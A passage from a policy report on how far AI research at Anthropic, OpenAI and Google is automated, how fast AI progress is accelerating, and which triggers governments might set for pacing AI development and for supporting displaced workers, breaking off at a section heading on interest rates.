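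The highest figures come from measuring how much code AI writes. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). AI writes more than 75 percent of production code at Google, but Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that only 11.9 percent of code changes there went through with little human involvement. So people were still directing or correcting the AI in most cases.

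AI contributes least to choosing what to work on. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Its staff credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, iXBT reports that some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of these researchers doubted that people would stay better than AI at judging ideas for long.

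AI has also done poorly at original research in tests by outsiders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This is a hard standard, because most ideas human researchers try never become a successful paper.

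*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader test from the company Scale AI, with 45 tasks written by about 60 AI researchers. An agent's score is the share of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible result. For example, if the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the agent solves 74 percent, the agent has closed 71 percent of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7 percent, but no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training tasks. The best possible result on many tasks is perfection, which human researchers might not reach either, so Astra's score doesn't mean that AI can do 30 percent of AI research.

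Anthropic has published a more favourable comparison. IFP reports that in a project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent. The comparison involved only one problem and two people, so it shows that AI can sometimes beat researchers at proposing and testing hypotheses, but not how often.

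### What researchers gain

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR, which saw the polls during an investigation at Anthropic, considered them very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't necessarily speed up the company. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

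OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. According to iXBT, the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, a team willing to lose 40 percent of its members values the agents as a 1.7-fold gain for each person who remains (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7). The answers are still opinions, but asking about a trade-off makes it harder to exaggerate the agents' value.

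Research output is easier to count than to interpret. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown. More agents, more chips and better tools all increase the number of experiments, but the additional experiments may not teach researchers much.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

The best evidence on pace comes from the same 11-week METR investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on scores for unreleased models, computing records and about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

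METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

The employees' twelvefold gain and the 1.9-fold pace could both be right. By the formula above, if AI speeds up 12-fold the tasks that took about 52 percent of the original time, the overall speed-up is 1.9-fold. This doesn't make the polls reliable, but it shows how much the work that AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall gain.

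Other ways of measuring the pace give lower numbers:

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same models, with the benchmarks analysed in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's internal index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 | About 1.2 times |
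| Epoch AI's own index, as of August 2026 | No recent speed-up |

The second and third rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The fourth row compares OpenAI's 16.4 index points a year with Epoch AI's 14, both from iXBT. The last row comes from IFP.

Much of the disagreement is about which models to count. Epoch AI's August figure predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and public rankings omit unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

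METR gives two reasons its number could still be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for a doubling is weaker, and for a similar change across the industry it is weaker still.

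Extrapolating these trends gives very different dates. In a simple forecast cited by IFP, METR estimates that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's internal data and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The difference of about five years depends on which trend the forecaster extends and whether bottlenecks appear. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it received more data and has little confidence in this conclusion.

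More data might not settle whether automating AI research will accelerate progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop about automated AI research that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, explains that experts start from different assumptions about how research works. Someone who believes that computing power limits progress can see AI take over more and more tasks and still expect no acceleration. The workshop's participants nevertheless saw automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, and CSET recommends preparing now because it may be impossible to confirm or rule out an explosive acceleration beforehand. In the METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot, success at month-long research projects brought the two sides closer together than any other result.

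### Whether half of AI research is automated

As of late 2026, whether AI has met RAND's second sample trigger, the substantial automation of more than half of AI research, depends on what the percentage counts:

| What is counted | Latest figure | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% written by Claude | Yes |
| Working time at OpenAI, people and agents together | About 76% by agents in August | Yes |
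| Two-to-four-hour tasks handed to OpenAI's agents | 46% completed unaided | Not quite |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks handed to OpenAI's agents | 35% completed unaided | No |
| Code changes at Google | 11.9% with little human involvement | No |
| Central ideas behind OpenAI's newest models | A few developed with AI | No |

The second row is based on OpenAI's report that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. This is a poor measure of automation because an agent can run for hours without achieving anything.

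A better denominator would be the hours people spent on each kind of research in a fixed year before agents did much of it, such as 2024. People move to whatever work AI can't yet do, and OpenAI observes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If the denominator were the hours people work now, AI could keep taking over tasks while the measured share of research that is automated hardly changed.

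Epoch AI has divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Auditors could draw a random sample of work from each phase, including work that nobody hands to AI, and weight it by the hours worked in the fixed year. They would count a task as automated only if AI finished it without help and the team used the result. If researchers hand over tasks that make up 60 percent of those hours, and agents complete 46 percent of them unaided, AI has automated about 28 percent of the research (0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.28).

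By this standard, OpenAI had probably not reached half by October, although Anthropic would have passed half if measured by lines of code. An agency that adopted RAND's wording without specifying a denominator should still begin its review, because a review requires few resources and the threshold has already been met under some reasonable readings.

Fifty percent is a sensible threshold for an early warning. Under Amdahl's law, automating half the original hours at most doubles the pace, while automating 75 percent allows a fourfold gain and 90 percent a tenfold one. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes after the trigger, though perhaps soon after it. The auditors should also publish the result for each phase separately. If AI did everything except decide what to work on, the total might be above 90 percent, but the few remaining hours of human judgment would limit the pace.

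Companies can also base a trigger on the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. A pace trigger measures what planners worry about, but it reacts late and imprecisely. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the speed-up, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above the threshold of two. An agency could use the share of research that is automated to decide when to start preparations, and the pace to decide on costlier measures.

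### Proposed responses

Rachel Steratore, one of the RAND report's four authors, thinks preparation should happen now, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The proposals differ mainly in how much they would slow AI development and who would have to agree.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify when anyone should use these to slow development. Fist and Khan, who co-wrote the IFP report, write that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. IFP notes that the signatories gave no specific justification for their premises that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous and that pacing is a good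 answer. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation but considers the dangers much harder to assess.

IFP turns pacing into an if-then rule. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, government incentives would move computing power and staff from those activities towards wider use of existing AI, research on safety, or society's resilience. Like the security rule that Painter described, this should be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will ever reach a threshold. IFP proposes that any measure taken now should:

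- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be worthwhile even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers.

Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and a data centre where outsiders can verify what the computers are doing. Other recommendations would extend America's lead over China to gain time. A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the lead could require more of the internal acceleration that pacing is meant to restrain. IFP leaves the thresholds, which are the hardest part of the trigger, to later analysis.

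OpenAI's experience suggests that where the freed resources go needs as much attention as the threshold. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, and within a week the computing power used for Astra-class models in the analysed training work fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost. Researchers mostly switched to work the new rules still allowed. A government that wants the computing power to go to safety research has to require or pay for that, because restricting one activity won't redirect the computing power there.

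The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a much larger intervention. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes an agreement in which the United States and China would jointly control how fast AI advances. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make it work:

1. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
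2. They trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. They choose a speed of development that leaves time for safety work.

The group calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent. Going too slowly also has risks, since arms control agreements tend to collapse and better chips will eventually make dangerous models cheap to train. The plan depends on unusual foresight in Washington and agreement in Beijing, so its individual parts are more useful for contingency planning than the whole. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to build, and time horizons would grow 8-fold to 64-fold over that time if they doubled every four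 months. A government that waited for the trigger before starting would probably have no way to verify the agreement. The employees, IFP and the AI Futures Project all want these tools built, so verification research is a good candidate for a robust measure.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, the loss would equal between a quarter and half of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models, but the losses from repeated waits would add up.

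Others think the costs of slowing may outweigh the benefits. A slowdown would postpone the new medicines and faster economic growth that advanced AI could bring. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's earlier call for companies to slow down voluntarily, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, fears that the largest companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check.

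These objections are strongest against a slowdown that starts now and has no end date. They are weaker against building the means to slow down, which requires little by comparison and leaves the decision open. IFP adds that unprepared governments might respond to the first serious incident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres, that would also hold back useful AI. If a threshold were reached, however, the original disagreement would return, because a government would have to weigh the harm that slowing down is likely to prevent against the benefits it would delay, and consider whether foreign rivals would slow down too.

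### Who can see the figures

AI companies hold almost all the evidence on how far AI research is automated. CSET found in its workshop report that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that the first transparency laws do not focus on research automation. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement.

METR had more access than any regulator has reported having, but Anthropic had the right to redact the published version and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. So readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, such as why it saw no bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic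 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

This is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.9-fold estimate, and OpenAI publishes success rates by type of task, without revealing their methods. A reporting law could require companies to publish the share of research automated in each phase, the rate of human intervention and the pace of improvement, and to give the sensitive material to a government testing body in confidence. The law could base its list of that material on the data METR examined: scores of unreleased models, computing power by type of work, spending on agents, staffing, and records of research that AI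 had done on its own.

Sarma and colleagues expect companies to fear regulation, which gives them another reason to hesitate. A trigger adds to that fear, because a company that reports 51 percent may bring restrictions on itself. Its staff could split a project into small tasks to raise the figure for investors, or count routine approvals as human involvement to lower it for regulators. Outside auditors would therefore have to choose the sample and apply the definitions.

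They would also have to check any slowdown that followed. Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the training begin. It finds the delay more credible because Anthropic had also mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Reports on research automation would need to carry similar penalties and appear frequently. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the automated share of research could go from well below the trigger to well above it before an annual report arrived.

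## Economic statistics and support for workers

Job loss harms people over months and years, whereas a thief with a stolen AI model could do serious harm within days. This is the main reason RAND can advise governments to base help for workers on observed effects rather than test results. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see an advantage in waiting, because a government can then aim its help at problems that have appeared. Early warnings about jobs have also been a poor guide so far. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although the five-year period has not ended.

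The weakness of using economic statistics to trigger support for workers is delay. Dynan and her co-authors warn that economists need time to collect and interpret data, and that politicians then need time to agree. When Chinese imports hit American manufacturing in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. Employment in the affected places generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there, not because the people who had lost work found it again. To avoid repeating this, a government has to build the systems for delivering support well before a trigger activates them.

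### Jobs, layoffs and productivity in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to its lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The official rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, and 178,000 people left the labour force that month. International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports a labour force of 170.5 million, about a million smaller than a year earlier. Over that year, the unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point while the number of people with jobs hardly changed.

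Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration to explain this, though it could look like AI pushing people out of work unnoticed. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job also fell in November, by 547,000 to 5.5 million. If many displaced workers were giving up their job search, that number would probably have risen.

Payroll figures are a poor basis for a trigger because they change after publication. The government first reported 60,000 new jobs for September and later revised the figure to 3,000. The number of new jobs the economy needs has changed too. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that employers need to add between zero and 40,000 jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. A law written in 2024 to take effect whenever monthly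 job growth fell below 50,000 would now do so even in healthy months.

Employers laid off 1.6 million people in October, the fewest since mid-2024, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market*, and in late November first-time claims for unemployment benefits reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. CBS News reports that some companies, mostly in the technology industry, have announced AI-related layoffs.

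A company's own explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. Managers may prefer to attribute cuts to AI when the cause is poor sales, and if naming AI becomes expensive, they have a reason to leave it out. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey bill that would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. A bill in Congress would make large companies report such layoffs to the Department of Labor. Both bills would produce useful records, but the layoff counts alone should not trigger spending on support for workers.

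Changes in productivity are even harder to attribute to AI. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that AI made some workers more productive but had no visible effect on the economy as a whole. If national productivity jumped, the cause might be AI, a recovery in demand, or the closure of the least efficient firms. AI could also matter a great deal without any jump. Dynan and her co-authors cite the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, so gains from AI may only replace those that older technologies used to provide.

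Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, matters mostly for taxation. It can fall without anyone losing their job if profits grow faster than pay. A fall would not show that AI was the cause, since weaker competition would also raise profits.

### Exposed occupations and young workers

A better way to look for AI's effect is to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can't. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all jobs equally, such as a general slowdown.

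Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites two such studies as evidence that employment of entry-level workers has grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations: *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), and one by Anthropic's own researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026). In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead stresses that Anthropic's research found no rise in unemployment in those occupations, only slower hiring of younger workers.

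The two findings are consistent. A firm that stops recruiting graduates employs fewer young people without dismissing anyone, and the graduates may find other work or stay in education. Whether AI is the reason is less certain. Software is among the exposed fields, and if software companies hired too many people a few years ago, they would be recruiting fewer graduates now even without AI.

Other evidence from late 2026 is mixed. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. It also reports that economists think companies are leaving jobs unfilled because of a smaller workforce and uncertainty about AI and the war with Iran. But most of the job openings in October were in white-collar fields such as finance and insurance, where one would expect AI to reduce demand. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told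 Missoula Current that AI was holding back hiring in some industries and creating jobs in others.

Slower hiring could do serious harm even without layoffs. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points because they hired fewer people. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, firms laid people off, but unemployment rose by only 4.1 points because the cheaper AI also led firms to expand. These figures are not a forecast for the United States, since they depend on the model's assumptions, especially about how much more customers buy when prices fall. But the simulation shows that a government tracking only layoffs could miss severe displacement.

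### How an automatic trigger works

Economic policy has used tripwires for decades, though Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments can write good ones for AI capabilities. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has added weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it.

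The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, looks at how fast unemployment is rising instead of how high it is. Its condition is

average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

Averaging prevents one unusual month from triggering the response. In a bill summarised by the Office of Senator Bennet (2025), the same formula is one of several conditions for 13 extra weeks of benefits. Another is met when the three-month average reaches 5.5 percent, however slowly it rose.

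Suppose Congress has approved extra cash and training for displaced workers, to begin when the Sahm rule is triggered. Unemployment has been steady at 4.0 percent when AI starts to raise it by 0.2 percentage points a month. With a labour force of 170.5 million, that adds 341,000 unemployed people each month.

| Event | Month | Additional people out of work |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly rate passes 4.5% | 3 | 1.0 million |
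| The three-month average passes 4.5% | 4 | 1.4 million |
| The government publishes that figure | 5 | 1.7 million |
| Money flows, if states need two months to start paying | 7 | 2.4 million |
| Money flows, if Congress and the states need eight months | 13 | 4.4 million |

The average crosses the threshold a month late because it still includes earlier, better months. In this example, a more sensitive threshold of 0.3 points would save one month but cause more false alarms. Having the law and the payment system ready would save six months, so better preparation would help far more people than refining the formula.

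Ordinary unemployment insurance covers part of the gap. According to Dynan and colleagues, it generally replaces about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. People who lost their jobs in the first month would run out of benefits around month seven, just as the prepared programme began to pay. Under the slower programme, everyone displaced in the first seven months could run out before help arrived. That would be 2.4 million people if all of them qualified and none found work.

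### Displacement that a national rate can miss

The example assumed a fast rise. If AI instead added 0.04 percentage points a month to the unemployment rate, the rate would rise by 0.48 points a year and never meet the Sahm rule. Bennet's 5.5 percent condition would be met only after more than three years, with over 2.5 million more people out of work. A programme therefore needs conditions for both the level of unemployment and the change in it.

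Displacement concentrated in a few occupations is harder to detect. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of the jobs in a group of occupations that employs two million people. If all 400,000 workers look for new jobs, national unemployment rises by 0.23 points, less than half the rise that triggers the Sahm rule. If half of them quickly take worse-paid work or retire, it rises by about 0.12 points, hardly more than the rounding in the published rate. Many of the 400,000 may still have lost most of the value of their training.

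California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) describes a tracker that the state launched in June to match unemployment claims with estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. The state updates it monthly and wants to use it to decide where to offer job-search help and retraining, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026).

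In the example of the 400,000 workers, such a tracker would probably show a clear jump. It would show much less if employers only stopped hiring, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits, and many gig workers aren't covered. The government would need to add figures on hiring by age and occupation, perhaps from employers' payroll records. Faster data can also conflict with official figures. For November, the payroll company ADP estimated a gain of 76,000 jobs while the official survey showed a loss of 6,000, partly because the two count different people as employed.

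A trigger for a particular occupation need not require proof that AI caused the job losses. The United States tried to separate workers by the cause of their job loss under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people displaced by international trade that has lapsed for anyone laid off after June 2022. Dynan and her co-authors expect AI's effects to be even harder to isolate because it affects the whole economy, and they see no obvious reason to treat people displaced by AI better than those displaced by other technologies. They suggest looking instead for evidence of structural change, such as mass layoffs, shrinking employment in an occupation, or a large drop in pay when a worker finds a new job.

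The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI on similar grounds, because part of the company's plan would limit help to workers affected by displacement in particular industries. A sensible compromise would be to use occupational data to decide where to send advisers and open training places, while giving basic income support to anyone who loses a job.

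### Where proposals set the threshold

Current proposals set widely different thresholds. The last column applies these thresholds to the labour force of November 2026, when about 6.9 million people were unemployed.

| Proposal | Unemployment threshold | Response | People unemployed at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet's bill | A rise of 0.5 points, here from 4.0% | 13 more weeks of benefits | 7.7 million |
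| Bennet's bill | 5.5% | 13 more weeks of benefits | 9.4 million |
| Senator Ron Wyden's bill | 8.5% | 52 weeks of benefits, twice the usual maximum | 14.5 million |
| Anthropic, first tier | About 5% | Savings accounts invested in shares, wage insurance, training | 8.5 million |
| Anthropic, second tier | About 10% | Longer benefits, payments for basic needs, rules on the pace of displacement | 17 million |
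| Anthropic, third tier | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes | At least 24 million |

The figure in the last row is a rough minimum, based on the 1930s, when unemployment stayed above 14 percent for a decade.

Anthropic's tiers describe scenarios and are not draft legislation. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of income, and to set up a small unit to track AI through the economy sector by sector. It puts the savings accounts in the first tier because they need years to grow. In the second tier, at around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support government rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they apply to every firm. But at the pace in the worked example, unemployment would take two and a half years to climb from 4 to 10 percent, and more than ten million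 additional people would be out of work before those rules applied. Anthropic also earns money from the adoption these rules would slow, which is a reason for someone else to set the threshold.

Wyden's 8.5 percent threshold would come too late as the first step of a scale, but it would work as the upper step of one that starts much lower.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption exceeds defined thresholds. According to The Decoder, the support would end once conditions stabilised. That suits a recession, but conditions can also stabilise with unemployment still high. The Extended Benefits programme already has this problem. The Office of Senator Bennet (2024) wants to remove its rules that compare current unemployment with earlier years, because they can keep the extra weeks of benefits from starting when unemployment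 has been high for a long time. If AI permanently reduced the demand for some kinds of work, a programme with such a rule would stop helping people once high unemployment had become normal.

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, goes further and proposes direct payments to Americans that start automatically on economic triggers. Bourne replies in Semafor that it is fruitless to debate an unaffordable entitlement for a crisis nobody has yet seen. A trigger partly answers this objection, because nothing is spent unless it is met, but the payments could still be unaffordable once they start. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. An ordinary recession could also set off a programme tied to unemployment. That hardly matters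 for longer unemployment benefits, which people need in any recession, but starting a universal income by mistake would be extremely expensive.

### What has to exist before the trigger is met

RAND ran 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026. In each, 10 to 16 former officials, business and civil-society leaders and AI policy experts spent about two hours working through an economic or social crisis caused by AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game expected worker displacement to outpace retraining, unemployment systems and job programmes. Players also feared that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. They found no easy answer to competition with China, since adopting AI faster to keep up could worsen unrest at home, while slowing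 down could make the United States lose economic and geopolitical ground.

The report recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and having legislators authorise emergency fiscal tools in advance, to take effect when worker displacement crosses a threshold. It also recommends that governments try out shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care before a crisis leaves no time to deliberate. The games can't show how likely such a crisis is, because the organisers put the players in one. They are better evidence of where experienced people expect the system to fail, and experience from the pandemic supports those expectations.

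In 2020 many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems. Anthropic's review of the evidence describes systems that could not handle the number of claims, took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief by an American workers' rights organisation, treats the pandemic as a recent test of whether the system can cope with mass displacement. Replacing the computers, setting up identity checks and rehearsing a change in benefits are robust measures because states can do them without knowing whether or when AGI will arrive.

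Money alone would not be enough if old jobs didn't come back. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the system was designed for temporary job loss and recessions, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work available. Dynan and her co-authors discuss two additions:

- **Wage insurance** tops up the pay of people who have to accept a worse job. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. One study found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run, though Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.
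- **Retraining** has a poor average record, but programmes that screen applicants, teach skills for industries that are hiring and help participants with other problems have produced large and lasting gains in earnings.

A government can't create good training programmes in the two months between a trigger and the first payment. It could run small versions of both schemes now, as Dynan and her co-authors suggest, and expand them when the trigger is met. They think this might not cost much even if AI falls short of expectations, since trade and other technologies will keep displacing workers.

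How generous the help should be is harder to settle in advance. Research cited by Dynan and her co-authors found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out, so longer benefits could delay their return to work. Anthropic cites studies finding that extensions during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking. Both findings can be true, because searching harder achieves less when jobs are scarce. This is a good reason to make benefits last longer when unemployment is higher.

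### Paying for support when wages shrink

Displacement would also strain the budget that pays for displaced workers' support. The United States taxes work more heavily than capital, so when income moves from employees to owners, revenue can fall just as more people need help. Shenk and colleagues list this problem among the main findings of RAND's games.

A worker who earns $80,000 and is taxed at 25 percent pays $20,000. If her employer replaces her with AI and her whole salary becomes profit taxed at 15 percent, the government collects $12,000, which is $8,000 less. If she receives unemployment benefits of half her former wage for 26 weeks, the government also pays out $20,000. The budget is then $28,000 worse off in the first year, or $28 billion for a million such workers. A cap on benefits would reduce the loss, and any extra output from the AI would bring back some revenue.

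Over the long run, growth could outweigh the loss. The 15 percent rate comes from the most disruptive of four scenarios in which Dynan and her co-authors project the federal debt over 30 years. In that scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by a full percentage point, employment falls by 6 percent, and all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt still ends up 49 percent of GDP lower than currently projected. If the same income were split between capital and highly paid labour, and so taxed at about 26 percent, debt would be 94 percent of GDP lower. The shift to capital would therefore remove about half of the fiscal benefit of faster growth.

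The projection is less reassuring than it sounds, because debt would still rise from about 100 percent of GDP today to roughly 125 percent, even without any new help for displaced workers. The projection also spreads the job losses over three decades. If they came within three years, workers would need support long before most of the extra growth arrived.

Some proposals would tie revenue to a trigger as well. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues would tax AI companies on the amount of text and other data their models process, raise the rate when unemployment rises, and spend the money on creating jobs. Revenue would tend to grow when it was needed. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, and the bill would tax useful and harmful applications alike.

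Dynan and her co-authors describe another option, in which the government starts buying company shares on the public's behalf once capital's share of national income rises above a set level. They warn against waiting for definitive proof of such a shift, because by then the people who had gained most from it might have enough political influence to block the purchases. Congress would therefore have to enact the trigger while the outcome was still uncertain.

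## Market prices, stress tests and investors' plans

Employment figures take weeks to appear and are often revised, but share and bond prices move within seconds of news. If investors expected AGI soon, their trades should move prices long before anyone lost a job to it. To use prices as a trigger, a planner has to know which way each one should move, and economists disagree about that.

### What investors have to plan for

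AGI could arrive early and ruin companies whose services it can replace, or AI progress could stall after companies have spent trillions of dollars on data centres. Political or security shocks could also leave expensive equipment idle. A conflict could cut off the supply of chips, or a government could keep a model off the market, as Lawfare reports the United States did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026.

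A holding that gains in one of these cases can lose in another. According to a table in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), AGI would raise the prices of assets that produce or complement it and lower the prices of assets it can replace. Shares in a staffing agency would therefore fall if AGI came early and hold their value if AI stalled. Shares in a chip maker would rise if AGI came early, but fall if AI stalled or a government blocked the company's exports.

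High prices for AI shares can reflect fear as well as optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a model in which investors worry that AI will reduce their own consumption, so they buy AI shares as insurance that would pay out just when they needed the money. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, wrote the preface and had AI agents generate the rest of the paper. Faster growth can even lower share prices by raising interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

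### Why AGI should raise interest rates

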